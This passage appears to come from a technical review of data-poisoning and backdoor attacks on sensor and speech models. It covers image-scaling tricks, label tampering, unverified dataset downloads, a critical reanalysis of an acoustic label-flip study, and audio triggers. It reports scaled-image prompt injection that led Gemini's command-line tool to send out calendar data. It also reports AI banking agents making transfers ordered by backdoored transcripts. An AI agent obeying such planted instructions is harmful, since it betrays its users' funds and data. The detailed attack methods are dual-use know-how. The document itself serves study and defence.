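They also used the scaling attack to hide a clean-label attack, in which the attacker blends a faint copy of one dog photograph into several cat photographs so that the model later classifies that dog as a cat. A careful reviewer might normally notice the faint dog, but here it appears only after the images are shrunk. The full-size files show cats with the correct label.

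The attacker has to know the scaling method and the model's input size. An insider would know both, and an outsider could often guess them, because the common software libraries offer few options. The experiment shows that the principle works in training, but it used only ordinary photographs and did not test thermal images or spectrograms.

Early checks for scaling attacks shrank an image, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. Quiring and Rieck found that these checks missed the black square because it affected too little of the picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) improved detection by using the regular spacing of the altered pixels, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. This check caught every attack that replaced the whole image and 90% of those that changed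 a small area, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it. Methods that examine the pixels directly caught at least three quarters of the small changes and remained effective against such an attacker.

Prevention is simpler than detection. Area scaling gives every pixel equal weight, so an attacker cannot use low-weight pixels to conceal changes to the others. However, it is slower and does not reveal tampering with the dataset.

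More recent work has mostly targeted deployed models. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images containing written instructions that become legible only when the images are shrunk. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini command-line tool followed such instructions and sent a user's calendar data to another email address. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87 to 91% against models that process both images and text.

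Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that their attack succeeded much more often when images were shrunk further. It succeeded 58.75% of the time when images went from 512 to 64 pixels a side, 17.68% at 128 pixels, and about 6% at 336.

All three studies attacked finished models, and none used the altered pictures to poison a victim's training set. But Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model receives, which is equally good advice for anyone reviewing a training set. The firm also expects fixed input sizes and poor scaling methods to be more common on phones and other small devices, where many sensor classifiers run. The summary of a related talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the concern to audio transformations,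 such as the one in the resampling example.

### Vendors, volunteers and insiders

An attacker with access to the labels can falsify them without this ingenuity. Outside companies often have that access for large driving datasets. *nuScenes by Aptiv ImageNet for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2019) announced that Scale AI had labelled nuScenes for the car technology company Aptiv. Scale AI says it also chose the categories, developed the instructions for labellers and managed quality checks. There is no sign that anyone abused this position, but an intruder at a company with all of these jobs could falsify many labels at once by changing the instructions. If the instructions said to leave out cyclists who are standing still, for example, honest workers would produce the false labels themselves.

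Honest inconsistency among labellers makes an attacker's changes to labels harder to detect, as with the New York volunteers. RoboticLab's *iseAuto Training Dataset*, which contains camera and LiDAR data from a driverless shuttle, comes with a warning that its labellers applied different standards to some small objects.

Singha and colleagues describe three ways for false labels to enter a gesture dataset. The people who record and label the gestures may lie, the operator may acquire mislabelled data from users or websites, or an outside firm hired to train the model may change the labels. They point out that a reviewer can easily spot a dog labelled as a cat, but that radar heatmaps of a push and a pull are much harder to tell apart. Their dataset contains 10,650 gestures by 25 volunteers, and unless someone filmed the sessions, a reviewer would have little to check the labels against.

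### Labels from another sensor

Developers can save labour by using one sensor's output to label another sensor's data. For instance, a program can draw boxes around cars in a camera image and transfer them to the LiDAR scan taken at the same moment. Anyone who can manipulate what the camera records could then corrupt the LiDAR labels without accessing any LiDAR files.

The first half of such an attack already exists. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used camera-based detector. If that detector were labelling LiDAR scans, the car would have no box, and the attack on the running detector would poison the LiDAR model by training it to treat the car's shape as background.

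The second half appears to be untested. The closest experiment that Parsons and Li mention is BadFusion, which puts a trigger in the camera image and leaves the LiDAR data unchanged. However, BadFusion's attacker changes the labels directly, and the model uses both sensors. To test the cross-sensor route, researchers would have to run an automatic labeller on tampered camera images, train a LiDAR model on the resulting labels, and compare it with a model trained on untampered data. The attack might well fail. The patch may work only from some angles, tracking software may fill in the missing boxes from neighbouring frames, and correctly labelled cars might far outnumber the hidden ones.

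An attacker could also alter the file that records how the two sensors are aligned. At a distance of 50 metres, a rotation error of one degree moves a label sideways by about 87 centimetres, enough to put a pedestrian's box on empty road. The error would affect every scan, so it would be easier to notice than a few missing boxes, unless the attacker applied it only to selected recordings.

### Downloading a dataset

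Most public sensor datasets are large archives on cloud storage. Motional hosts nuScenes on Amazon's cloud, where anyone can read it without an account, and Waymo distributes its driving data through Google's cloud. An outsider would generally need the owner's credentials to overwrite these files.

A hash from a trusted source would expose the change if the software that downloads the data checked it, but often it does not. The machine-learning library PyTorch includes a loader for the KITTI driving dataset that downloads one archive of camera images and another of labels. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.kitti* shows that the loader does not compare either archive with a hash. If the data is already on the computer, the loader checks only that the expected folders exist. A hash check is easy to add, since TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.kitti*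 includes a hash for KITTI's depth data and uses the same download function.

Some publishers provide their own hashes. *MD5 file checksums for DurLAR research data*, by Breckon, supplies them for a LiDAR dataset from Durham University, and RoboticLab provides them for the shuttle recordings. These hashes can detect damaged downloads, but not tampering by an attacker who can also replace the hashes.

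All three cases use MD5, which is also obsolete for security. PyTorch's developers note in their code that they do not use it for cryptography. A dishonest contributor can prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, but matching the hash of someone else's existing file is far harder.

DeepSig, the company behind RadioML, a popular set of radio signals, linked to the 2016 version over an unencrypted connection, so anyone controlling the network in between could have substituted another file. That version is also a Python pickle, a format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. The 2018 version, with two million examples, uses a different format. DeepSig now offers these datasets for historical and educational use, does not support them, and advises engineers to collect their own data.

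The dataset *nuplan-mini-sample*, hosted on Hugging Face, is a partial copy of the driving dataset nuPlan. It leaves out some LiDAR frames because of a limit on files per folder. The suggested fix is for users to add the original frames themselves, so the recordings and annotations may come from different places.

Legitimate software and dataset updates also change files. Users of MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training LiDAR detectors, generate a new manifest before training, and its instructions mention a nuScenes add-on that replaces the original category file. Waymo updated its motion dataset in October 2024 to improve the timing of traffic-light data. Someone who finds that a file has changed therefore has many innocent explanations to rule out.

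The best evidence about missing hashes comes from collections of web images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten datasets distributed as lists of links, often with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put any image at the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images.

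They then simulated the effect on their own copy of that dataset. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing any captions made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Only two of the ten datasets came with cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of the two and found that only one script per dataset could verify the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, those of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for the most widely used download program.

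Strict hash checks can discard usable data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 62%, though many had probably just changed size or format.

Most sensor datasets are archives stored in one place, so the domain-buying attack does not apply to them. Hashes are also much easier to use with such an archive, because its contents should not change between releases. Here too, publishing a hash achieves little if the download software does not check it.

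### The dispute over label access

Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to assume that an attacker can change the labels. Parsons and Li call that assumption "implausible" for LiDAR. They argue that crowdsourced or outsourced labels go through review, which would catch contradictions, and that driving companies that label their own data control the process tightly. Their attacker therefore changes only the point clouds. Singha and colleagues consider labels an obvious target. Dahme does too, and concludes that an attacker need not modify spectrograms.

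Parsons and Li are persuasive about a roadside attacker, who can place an object in front of a survey car but cannot reach the annotation files. Their argument is weaker for the other attackers they consider, who compromise data collection or distribution by a third party. KITTI's labels are in an archive next to the images, and someone who can replace one can probably replace the other. An attacker could also edit the manifest after the reviewers have finished, and nobody may look at those labels again. By contrast, Dahme, and Singha and colleagues, assume access to the labels and measure the damage, but neither study shows that an outsider has obtained such access.

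Differences between the sensors may explain part of the disagreement. A reviewer can check a LiDAR box against a camera image, but a radar heatmap of a hand gesture provides much less evidence for judging whether its label is correct.

Labelling companies could settle much of this by planting known false labels in their normal work and counting how many the reviewers correct. The test would have to cover each kind of sensor and include both random errors and plausible confusions, such as push for pull. Even weak review might help. Dahme's smallest attack succeeded with 48 relabelled trucks. If reviewers caught each false label independently with a probability of only 5%, they would have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁸) of catching at least one. But one mislabelled truck looks like an ordinary mistake, so the test should also record whether anyone looks for more false labels after finding one.

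Access records would supply the rest of the evidence by showing how many people and programs can still change a label after its final review, and whether anyone compares the reviewed labels with those the training program loads.

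## Why losing a rare class can leave overall accuracy unchanged

Overall accuracy is the share of test samples that a classifier gets right, so it depends mostly on the common classes. On a road where 3 vehicles in 100 are trucks, a classifier that never reports a truck can still be right 97% of the time. An attacker with access to the labels could therefore make a classifier miss trucks while barely changing its overall accuracy.

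Dahme, the preprint's only author, tested such an attack in the same study that rated the pipeline stages. The preprint is dated 2025 but appeared online in February 2026. In *Why I’m Joining Hack VC as Partner and CTO*, Dahme describes becoming chief technology officer of a venture capital firm that invests in crypto and AI, and believes the two together can build more trustworthy systems. Dahme therefore has a professional interest in cryptographic signing, the main defence the paper recommends. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but no one appears to have replicated them independently.

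### The experiment on Melbourne traffic

The recordings come from a collection of Melbourne street sounds. *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024) describes its 20 recording points and six types of vehicle, in both free-flowing and stationary traffic. Dahme kept about 9,600 clips that each contain a single vehicle. Cars make up 84.4% of these clips, trams 6.3%, and trucks 2.7% (about 260 clips), while buses, motorcycles and bicycles make up between 2 and 3% each.

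Dahme converted each clip to a spectrogram with 128 pitch bands and trained a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a grid. The network has four convolutional blocks and scores each of the six classes. Training took 20 passes through the data.

The attack relabelled 48, 96 or 192 truck clips as "car" but did not change the recordings. Dahme trained three models for each number of relabelled clips, using a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for each model.

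| Trucks relabelled | Share of all clips | Overall accuracy | Test trucks called cars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

With 48 false labels in its training data, the model classified nearly every test truck as a car, but its overall accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of the clean model's.

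Dahme describes these rates as shares of the training labels, but the 48 false labels are 0.5% of all 9,600 clips. About 182 of the 260 trucks, or 70%, were in the training set, so the false labels affected 26% of the training trucks. If Dahme divided the other classes the same way, the training set held roughly 6,700 clips, and the false labels were about 0.7% of it.

### The accuracy bound

Let β be the share of trucks in the test set. Let T be the rise in the error rate on trucks after poisoning, and C the rise in the error rate on everything else. Overall accuracy then falls by

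βT + (1 − β)C.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, call T the target damage and C the collateral damage. If the poisoning affects only trucks, C is zero. An error rate cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, so T is at most 1 and accuracy can fall by at most β. For the Melbourne trucks, that limit is 2.7 points. Dahme rounds the share to 3%, multiplies it by a 96% loss and calculates a fall of about 2.9 points.

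The paper omits two conditions that the bound needs. Dahme defines β as the truck share of the training examples, but developers measure accuracy on the test set. If they tested the same model on equal numbers of all six classes, losing the trucks could lower accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, however rare trucks were in training. The two shares were probably about equal in this experiment, so the mistake hardly changes the numbers.

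The errors must also stay within the targeted class. If the false labels led the model to misclassify another 2% of the other vehicles, accuracy could fall by about 4.6 points in total. C can also be negative, because a clean model usually mistakes some cars for trucks, and a poisoned model that no longer predicts trucks will classify those cars correctly. The attack can then leave accuracy unchanged or raise it.

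The bound is tighter if the clean model recognises few trucks, because poisoning can only reduce accuracy on trucks that the model would otherwise classify correctly. If the clean model recognises only 40% of trucks, losing the class lowers overall accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

Dahme concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to checks of overall accuracy. That is too strong, because a small drop can still be noticeable. Dahme argues that 2.9 points is less than the normal variation between training runs, but the paper does not report that variation. With about 1,440 test clips, the standard error from sampling the clips is roughly 0.9 points, and comparing two models on the same clips would be even more sensitive. A developer who kept the previous model's score might well notice a loss of 2.7 points, though the score would not show that trucks were the affected class.

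### Did the clean model recognise trucks?

The size of the attack's effect depends on how many trucks the model recognised beforehand, but the paper's only per-class result for the clean model is the "about 0%" in the table. A calculation from the published figures, which Dahme does not make, suggests a problem.

The paper does not state how many trucks were in the test set, but a test set with 39 reproduces all three of its intervals exactly. That is also 15% of 260, which fits a common split of 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. At the lowest rate, the poisoned models classified an average of about 37 of the 39 trucks as cars. If the clean model had recognised all of them, misclassifying 37 of the 1,440 clips should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the table shows no fall.

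The simplest explanation is that the clean model already missed most of the trucks. A model that always answered "car" would score 84.4% on this mix of vehicles, only 3.2 points less than the clean model. If the clean model got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. If it had recognised every car and every truck, it could have recognised almost no trams, buses, motorcycles or bicycles.

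Other researchers have trained unpoisoned models that behave this way. The classifier that Abeßer and colleagues built in Ilmenau misclassified 60% of trucks as cars. Ashhad, Goenka and colleagues used the same German recordings in *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023), and their model reached 94.24% overall accuracy while recognising only 22% of the trucks. They also played clips to 20 people, who mistook 61% of the trucks for cars. The trucks that listeners and models missed were quieter, probably because they had passed farther from the microphone.

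The Melbourne recordings may be no easier. *Automatic Detection of Vehicles based on Sound*, a student paper from the University of Agder in Norway, warns that a naive model trained on them learns to favour the common classes and ignore the rest. *MELAUDIS*, the paper that introduced the recordings and shares their name, reports 82.84% accuracy for its convolutional network. That is less than Dahme's model would score by always answering "car", though the mix of clips may differ.

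The obvious objection is that the clean model called almost no trucks cars, according to the "about 0%" in the first row. Unlike the other figures in its column, this one has no interval or decimal places, so it may have been assumed rather than measured. Even if it is correct, the clean model could have mistaken trucks for buses or trams. Those trucks would already have counted as errors, so calling them cars after the attack would not have changed overall accuracy.

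Alternatively, the clean model may have recognised trucks well, and the poisoned model may have made up for losing them by classifying more cars correctly. Abeßer and colleagues' network misclassified 2.6% of cars as trucks. The same error rate on Dahme's roughly 1,215 test cars would affect 32 of them. If the poisoned model classified those 32 correctly, it would regain 2.2 of the 2.6 percentage points of accuracy lost on trucks. A confusion matrix for the clean model, which shows how often it gives each answer for each true class, would show which explanation is right.

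The results also hardly change as the attack grows. At the highest rate, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, although only about 182 were available for training. The program may have relabelled all 182 and printed the planned number, or it may have relabelled trucks in the validation set as well. Either way, those models probably trained on few or no correctly labelled trucks. Across three runs, they classified 112 of 117 test trucks as cars, the same number as the models trained with 48 false labels and about 134 correctly labelled trucks.

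Dahme takes the flat results as a sign that fewer than 48 false labels might be enough, since an attack can reach its full effect early. But a network that never learned to recognise trucks would produce the same results. Runs with five or ten false labels could distinguish these two explanations, because a network that had learned to recognise trucks should get gradually worse at it as false labels are added.

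Because of these gaps, the claim that 48 false labels caused the failure is unproven. The gaps do not affect the accuracy bound or the finding that the poisoned models missed at least 19 in 20 trucks while scoring 87.6%. If the clean model also missed them, its respectable accuracy score would have hidden the same failure without any attack.

### Why the trigger made no difference

Dahme's other experiment was an attempt to plant a backdoor. As before, 0.5% of the clips were relabelled, but the bright square described earlier was also stamped onto their spectrograms. A working backdoor would have affected only the trucks with the square, but the results were the same for trucks without it.

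| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 87.44% |
| Trucks without the square called cars | 94.87% |
| Trucks with the square called cars | 94.87% |

Both percentages correspond to 37 of 39 trucks. Dahme calls this "trigger-dominance collapse" and attributes it to how much of the class the attack relabelled: 48 of 182 training trucks, about 26%. Too few clean examples remained for the model to learn what a truck sounds like, so the backdoor became an ordinary label flip.

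This explanation is plausible only if most trucks were already hard to tell from cars. Suppose the training set contains a group of similar sounds from 10 trucks and 6 cars. A model that picks the most common label will answer "truck". If an attacker relabels 3 of the trucks as cars, the group has 7 truck labels and 9 car labels, and the model will answer "car". But if the group contains 10 trucks and no cars, relabelling 3 of them still leaves 7 truck labels against 3 car labels. Relabelling 26% of the trucks changes the most common label only if the group has at least about one car for every two trucks. To lose 95% of all trucks this way, nearly all of them would have to be in groups with at least that proportion of cars.

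A real network does not count labels in neat groups, and a training set that is 84% cars may push doubtful cases towards "car" more strongly than this example suggests. The same result would also appear if the clean model had already missed the trucks, because the trigger would then have almost no correct answers to change.

The experiment therefore can't show whether the network learned the trigger. Dahme could check by stamping the square onto test buses. If the network classified more of them as cars with the square than without it, it had learned to associate the square with cars. Another good test would be to add the trigger to only a few trucks, which would leave most of the class intact.

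The explanation depends on the fraction of the class that the attacker relabels, so the result does not show that backdoors generally fail in rare classes. A rare class can still have many examples. In a dataset with a million labelled objects, a class that makes up 1% has 10,000 examples. Relabelling 48 of those would affect less than half a percent of the class, while relabelling 26% would require 2,600 false labels. In both cases, errors on the class could lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

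### Attacks on subpopulations

Jagielski and colleagues provide better evidence that a few false labels can damage one group and spare the rest. They studied subpopulations, which are groups of similar samples that may be smaller than a class, such as cars of one colour. Their attacker can add falsely labelled samples from the chosen group, but cannot edit the existing training data. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between those that degrade the whole model and those that target particular known samples. Dahme's label flip also falls between the two, because it is meant to affect trucks that nobody has recorded yet.

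In one case, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 images to a training set of 25,000 and produced a 74% error rate on one group in CIFAR-10, the image dataset used in the scaling experiments. Accuracy outside the group stayed close to the clean model's. The added images were about 0.5% of the training set, the same as Dahme's headline rate. Jagielski and colleagues also measured the damage to the target group against a clean model on unseen samples, a comparison the acoustic study lacks.

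That was an unusually vulnerable group. In census records and face photographs, the team added one false sample for every two genuine ones in a group. Across the ten worst-affected groups, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for the census data and 5 for the faces. In the single worst-affected group, it rose by 31 and 40 points, respectively. Dahme's lightest attack used roughly one false label for every three correct ones, and it raised the error rate by about 96 points if the clean model never classified a truck as a car.

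The two experiments differ in ways that could favour Dahme's attack. Relabelling removes a correct example as well as adding a false one, and none of the other datasets was recorded from traffic that was 84% cars. Even so, an effect that much larger from less poisoning should be checked against a measured baseline.

The census results also show that figures for small groups can be unstable. Using two false samples per genuine sample instead of one reduced the damage to the worst group from 47 points to 25. The groups in that test held between 10 and 100 records, so a few changed answers could alter the result substantially. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later found that vulnerability still varied widely between groups in the same census data when the attacker used stronger methods. A single result for trucks is therefore weak evidence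 of how easily an attacker could make the same model miss buses or bicycles.

### Per-class scores

Reporting a score for each class reveals failures that overall accuracy can hide. One useful score is recall, the share of a class's test samples that the model classifies correctly. Dahme's poisoned models had a truck recall of at most about 5%, which would be obvious in a per-class table. Averaging recall across the six classes also helps detect a model that labels every sample "car", since it would score 84.4% overall but only 16.7% on this average.

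Choosing models by overall accuracy can favour those that miss rare classes. Ashhad and colleagues retrained their network on a more balanced mix of vehicles, and truck recall rose from 22% to 84%. Car recall fell from 98% to 64%, mainly because the network now misclassified many cars as trucks. The recall figures imply that overall accuracy fell from 94% to about 83%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would keep the original network, which missed most trucks.

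Dahme rates per-class scores as able to detect a label flip but not a backdoor. They usually miss backdoors because ordinary test samples do not contain the trigger. But Dahme's backdoor also made the model miss 37 of 39 ordinary trucks, which a confusion matrix would have exposed. The rating applies to a backdoor that affects only samples containing the trigger, which the experiment did not produce.

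Like attack success rates, per-class scores mean little without a clean model for comparison. They are also unreliable without enough test samples. With 39 truck clips, a fall in recall from 60% to 50% is a difference of four clips, which chance could easily produce. Measuring a recall near 50% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 truck clips, more than the 260 in the entire Melbourne dataset.

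An attacker can also target a group within a class, and the accuracy bound then applies to the class score. If refuse trucks made up a tenth of all test trucks, a model could miss all of them and lose at most 10 percentage points of truck recall. Developers can also report scores by street, distance or type of truck, but each further division leaves fewer samples to measure each score.

### Extension to other sensors

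Dahme argues that the same weakness affects thermal, radio, radar and LiDAR classifiers. An attacker might relabel pedestrians in thermal images as background, or cyclists in radar data as clutter. The target might also be a rare drone transmitter that makes up less than 1% of radio recordings, or cyclists or debris in LiDAR scans. The paper tests none of these cases.

The accuracy bound carries over to any classifier that sorts a fixed set of samples, because it is arithmetic and does not depend on the sensor. It probably fits the radio example best. If a drone transmitter supplied 1% of the test recordings, a model that stopped recognizing it would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, provided its other answers stayed the same.

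This reasoning fits many thermal, radar and LiDAR systems less well, because they have to find objects as well as name them. Relabelling a pedestrian as background in such a dataset means deleting the box around the person. Overall accuracy is hard to define for these systems, since there is no natural way to count the objects a model correctly did not report in an empty scene. Researchers instead usually count missed objects and false alarms for each class. For example, the standard detection score for nuScenes averages the results of ten classes and gives each the same weight, however rare it is. An attack that wiped out one class could lower that score by up to ten points, and the class's own score would drop to zero.

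The acoustic experiment does not show how many false labels such an attack would take. Many trucks in the traffic recordings sounded like cars even to human listeners, whereas a pedestrian in a thermal image may look nothing like the background. A driving dataset may also show the same cyclist in dozens of consecutive frames, so an attacker who changed only a few of those labels would leave many correct examples of that cyclist.

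## Poisoned sound recordings

A microphone records the sum of all the sounds that reach it, so anyone nearby can add a trigger to a recording without opening the file or spoiling the speech. A false object in a LiDAR scan, by contrast, usually hides whatever is behind it. Listeners may miss an audio trigger because it is too high-pitched or too quiet to hear, or because it is a noise they would expect in the background, such as a dog barking.

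Strangers also supply much of the speech that developers train on. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) notes that volunteers often both contribute and check the recordings in a dataset. According to *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), training a speech recognition system can take thousands or millions of recordings, too many for anyone to check by hand.

Most published attacks on speech models require changing labels as well as audio, and a bystander with a loudspeaker can't change labels. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training recordings and relabels them with the answer that the trigger should later produce. Researchers usually add the trigger digitally. When they play it through a loudspeaker, they generally do so to activate the backdoor in a trained model, which does not show that playing the sound during data collection would have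 planted the backdoor.

### Ultrasonic tones

Koffas and colleagues trained models to recognise single spoken words from one-second clips. They added a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, to some clips and relabelled them "on" or "off". In the larger of their two datasets, 80 poisoned clips made up 0.21% of the training clips. By splitting the tone into five short bursts, they reached attack success rates above 99% with less than 0.5% of the training clips poisoned. One of their three networks, which uses an attention mechanism to pick out the important moments in a clip, was harder to poison.

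They then put a poisoned model on a phone and played the tone through a laptop and through home cinema speakers. The cinema speakers activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away, but only in silence, because speech drowned out the tone. The tone could make the phone report a word nobody had said, but it could not reliably replace a spoken word.

*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) reports better results for triggers played aloud, in tests on wake words and speaker recognition. Its triggers are quieter than the background noise and use frequencies that ordinary phones and laptops can play. They succeeded at least 98% of the time when added to files and 81% when played aloud.

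### What resampling removes

Speech recognition systems usually work at 16,000 samples a second, too few to represent a tone above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues had to convert their clips from 16,000 to 44,100 samples a second before they could add the tone. They acknowledge that a lower sampling rate or a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, would defeat the attack.

Suppose an attacker adds a 20 kHz tone to a speech recording made at 48,000 samples a second, at a tenth of the speech's amplitude. If the resampling program's filter weakens everything above 8 kHz by 80 decibels, the tone's amplitude falls by a factor of 10,000, to a hundred-thousandth of the speech's. Even when the speech is as loud as a 16-bit file allows, the tone's amplitude is then about a third of the smallest step the file can record. The filter has effectively removed the trigger, so the model can't learn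 from it.

The tone stays in the recording if nobody lowers the sampling rate. The New York noise sensors record 48,000 samples a second, which is enough to capture it. Koffas and colleagues point out that some public speech services accept high sampling rates and that music classifiers need them.

It also survives, as an audible 4 kHz tone, if a script discards samples without filtering first. The attacker could then activate the backdoor inaudibly only if the running system also skipped the filter. Otherwise, they would have to play the 4 kHz tone, which people nearby would hear.

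Resampling doesn't help if the microphone has already converted the ultrasound to audible frequencies. A microphone's output is not perfectly proportional to the pressure on it, and part of the error grows with the square of the signal. Squaring the sum of two tones produces, among other things, a tone at the difference between their frequencies, so 40 kHz and 42 kHz together produce a tone at 2 kHz. A later filter can't separate that tone from any other 2 kHz sound.

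*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes attacks that use this effect to send silent commands to voice assistants but require special ultrasonic equipment. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a poisoning version in which the attacker puts the audible trace into the training files and later plays the ultrasound that produces it.

Hardware may be the larger obstacle. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* that consumer devices may not capture ultrasound reliably.

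### Background sounds and room echoes

Everyday sounds are practical backdoor triggers because any microphone records them and resampling leaves most of them intact. *Hidden in Plain Sound* used environmental sounds to plant backdoors in Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), software that detects when someone is speaking can weaken that attack because the trigger is not speech.

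In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced seven older attacks to test a detector. Their main model identified which of 251 people was reading from an audiobook. An attack that put an environmental sound in 20% of the training recordings succeeded every time when the test recordings were supplied as files. The researchers then played ten recordings containing the sound through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them on three phones. The attack again succeeded every time, both on this model and on a second one that recognised spoken commands.

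A room's echo can also be a trigger. Software can make any recording sound as if it were made in a particular room by applying that room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single sharp click. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed poisoning a model with the echo of one room. Speech in that room would then carry the trigger, so the attacker would not need to add any sound later. They report that the attack got past both human listeners and software that checks for a live speaker.

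In the reproduction by Wang and colleagues, again with 20% of the training recordings poisoned, the echo activated the backdoor on 97.9% of test files. Through the loudspeaker, it worked every time for speaker recognition and 93.3% of the time for commands. However, the recordings played already contained the artificial echo, so the test shows that the trigger still works after being played in a second room, but not that a real room would activate the backdoor by itself.

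A poisoning rate of 20% is very high, and lower rates can weaken an attack considerably. *MasterKey* (2023) attacked speaker verification, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The attack succeeded every time with 15% of the training data poisoned, but only about half the time with 3%. The paper also demonstrated the attack through the air and over a telephone line.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a snippet of synthetic speech as the trigger and reported high success at poisoning ratios they called low. However, the lowest ratio they tested was 10% of the training clips, whereas the ultrasonic attack needed less than 0.5%. They added the trigger only to audio files.

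### A speaker's own voice

Krčo and colleagues (October 2026) created a backdoor that needs no added sound. Its trigger is one particular person's voice, so the victim activates the backdoor by speaking. The researchers fine-tuned transcription models (trained finished models further on new data) until the models wrote "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke.

The attack needed only two minutes of real recordings of Dench, plus 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. On recordings from sessions held out of training, it worked 90.2% of the time with one version of Whisper and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. Other people's voices triggered it in 1.7% and 0% of clips, respectively. All of these tests used audio files rather than sound played through loudspeakers.

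The attacker here controls the whole fine-tuning process, so there is no poisoning rate comparable with those above. The researchers first trained the model to tell speakers apart, which an attacker with access only to a dataset could not do. They then trained it on the poisoned speech, repeated 12 times, alongside 3,920 clean clips. In a direct comparison, the speaker training barely changed the success rate for a fixed phrase (84.9% without it and 83.5% with it), although leaving it out made ordinary transcription worse. It did help a subtler attack that reversed the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing "not", which worked 35% of the time with the speaker training and 12.6% without it.

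Dench was also the easiest target. With four other actors, average success on Whisper ranged from 50% to 68%. Simulated background noise and echo reduced the rate for Dench only to 81.4% and 83.5%, but limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53.2%. This last figure is an average of three training runs with a spread of 49 percentage points, which is possible only if the attack failed almost completely in one run and worked almost every time in another.

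A careful developer might notice the damage to ordinary transcription. On one standard test, the poisoned Whisper got 13.2% of words wrong, up from 6.7%. Further fine-tuning on clean speech also cut the attack's success rate on Whisper to 2.3% or less, even without recordings of the target. This fine-tuning was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that combines speech and language, where one clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%.

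An undetected backdoor of this kind could also lead AI agents that read the transcripts to follow an attacker's instructions. In another experiment, the poisoned Whisper altered 93.2% of Dench's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. Four AI agents in a simulated banking system then received some of those transcripts and made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases.

### Backdoors in acoustic foundation models

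An acoustic foundation model learns from large amounts of unlabelled sound to produce general-purpose features. Developers download one and train a smaller model on those features for their own task. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, October 2026) showed that a backdoor in the shared model can spread to everything built on it. The attacker downloads a genuine model, retrains it and publishes the altered version, which is model poisoning in NIST's terminology.

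The attacker does not know what the victim will use the model for, so they cannot choose a false answer in advance. Instead, the retraining makes an early layer produce nearly the same output whenever the trigger sounds, whatever anyone is saying. The later layers then receive almost no information about the speech.

Yun and colleagues tested nine speech tasks with a siren as the trigger, and performance dropped sharply in all nine. A speech recogniser built on the altered model got 11.4% of words wrong without the siren and 98.4% with it. A recogniser built on the genuine model got only 14.4% wrong with the siren playing, so the noise alone does not explain the errors. The altered model's accuracy at speaker identification fell from 76.9% to 0.7% when the siren played. The genuine model scored 81.9% on that task without a siren, so the backdoor also reduced accuracy somewhat in normal use.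 A dog's bark, a flute and an oboe worked about as well as the siren.

They also tested speech recognition over the air, playing the speech and the siren from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from a laptop. The altered model got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 24.8% for the genuine one.

The backdoor survived the victim's own training in all nine tasks. Outside speech recognition, developers rarely retrain the foundation model itself, so the altered layers stay in place. Retraining a whole speech recogniser on at least 80 hours of labelled speech brought its error rate with the siren below 20%, but took about 13 times as much training as usual. With 60% of the network's weights removed, the recogniser still got 37.3% of words wrong with the siren, and its error rate without the siren doubled to 23.4%.

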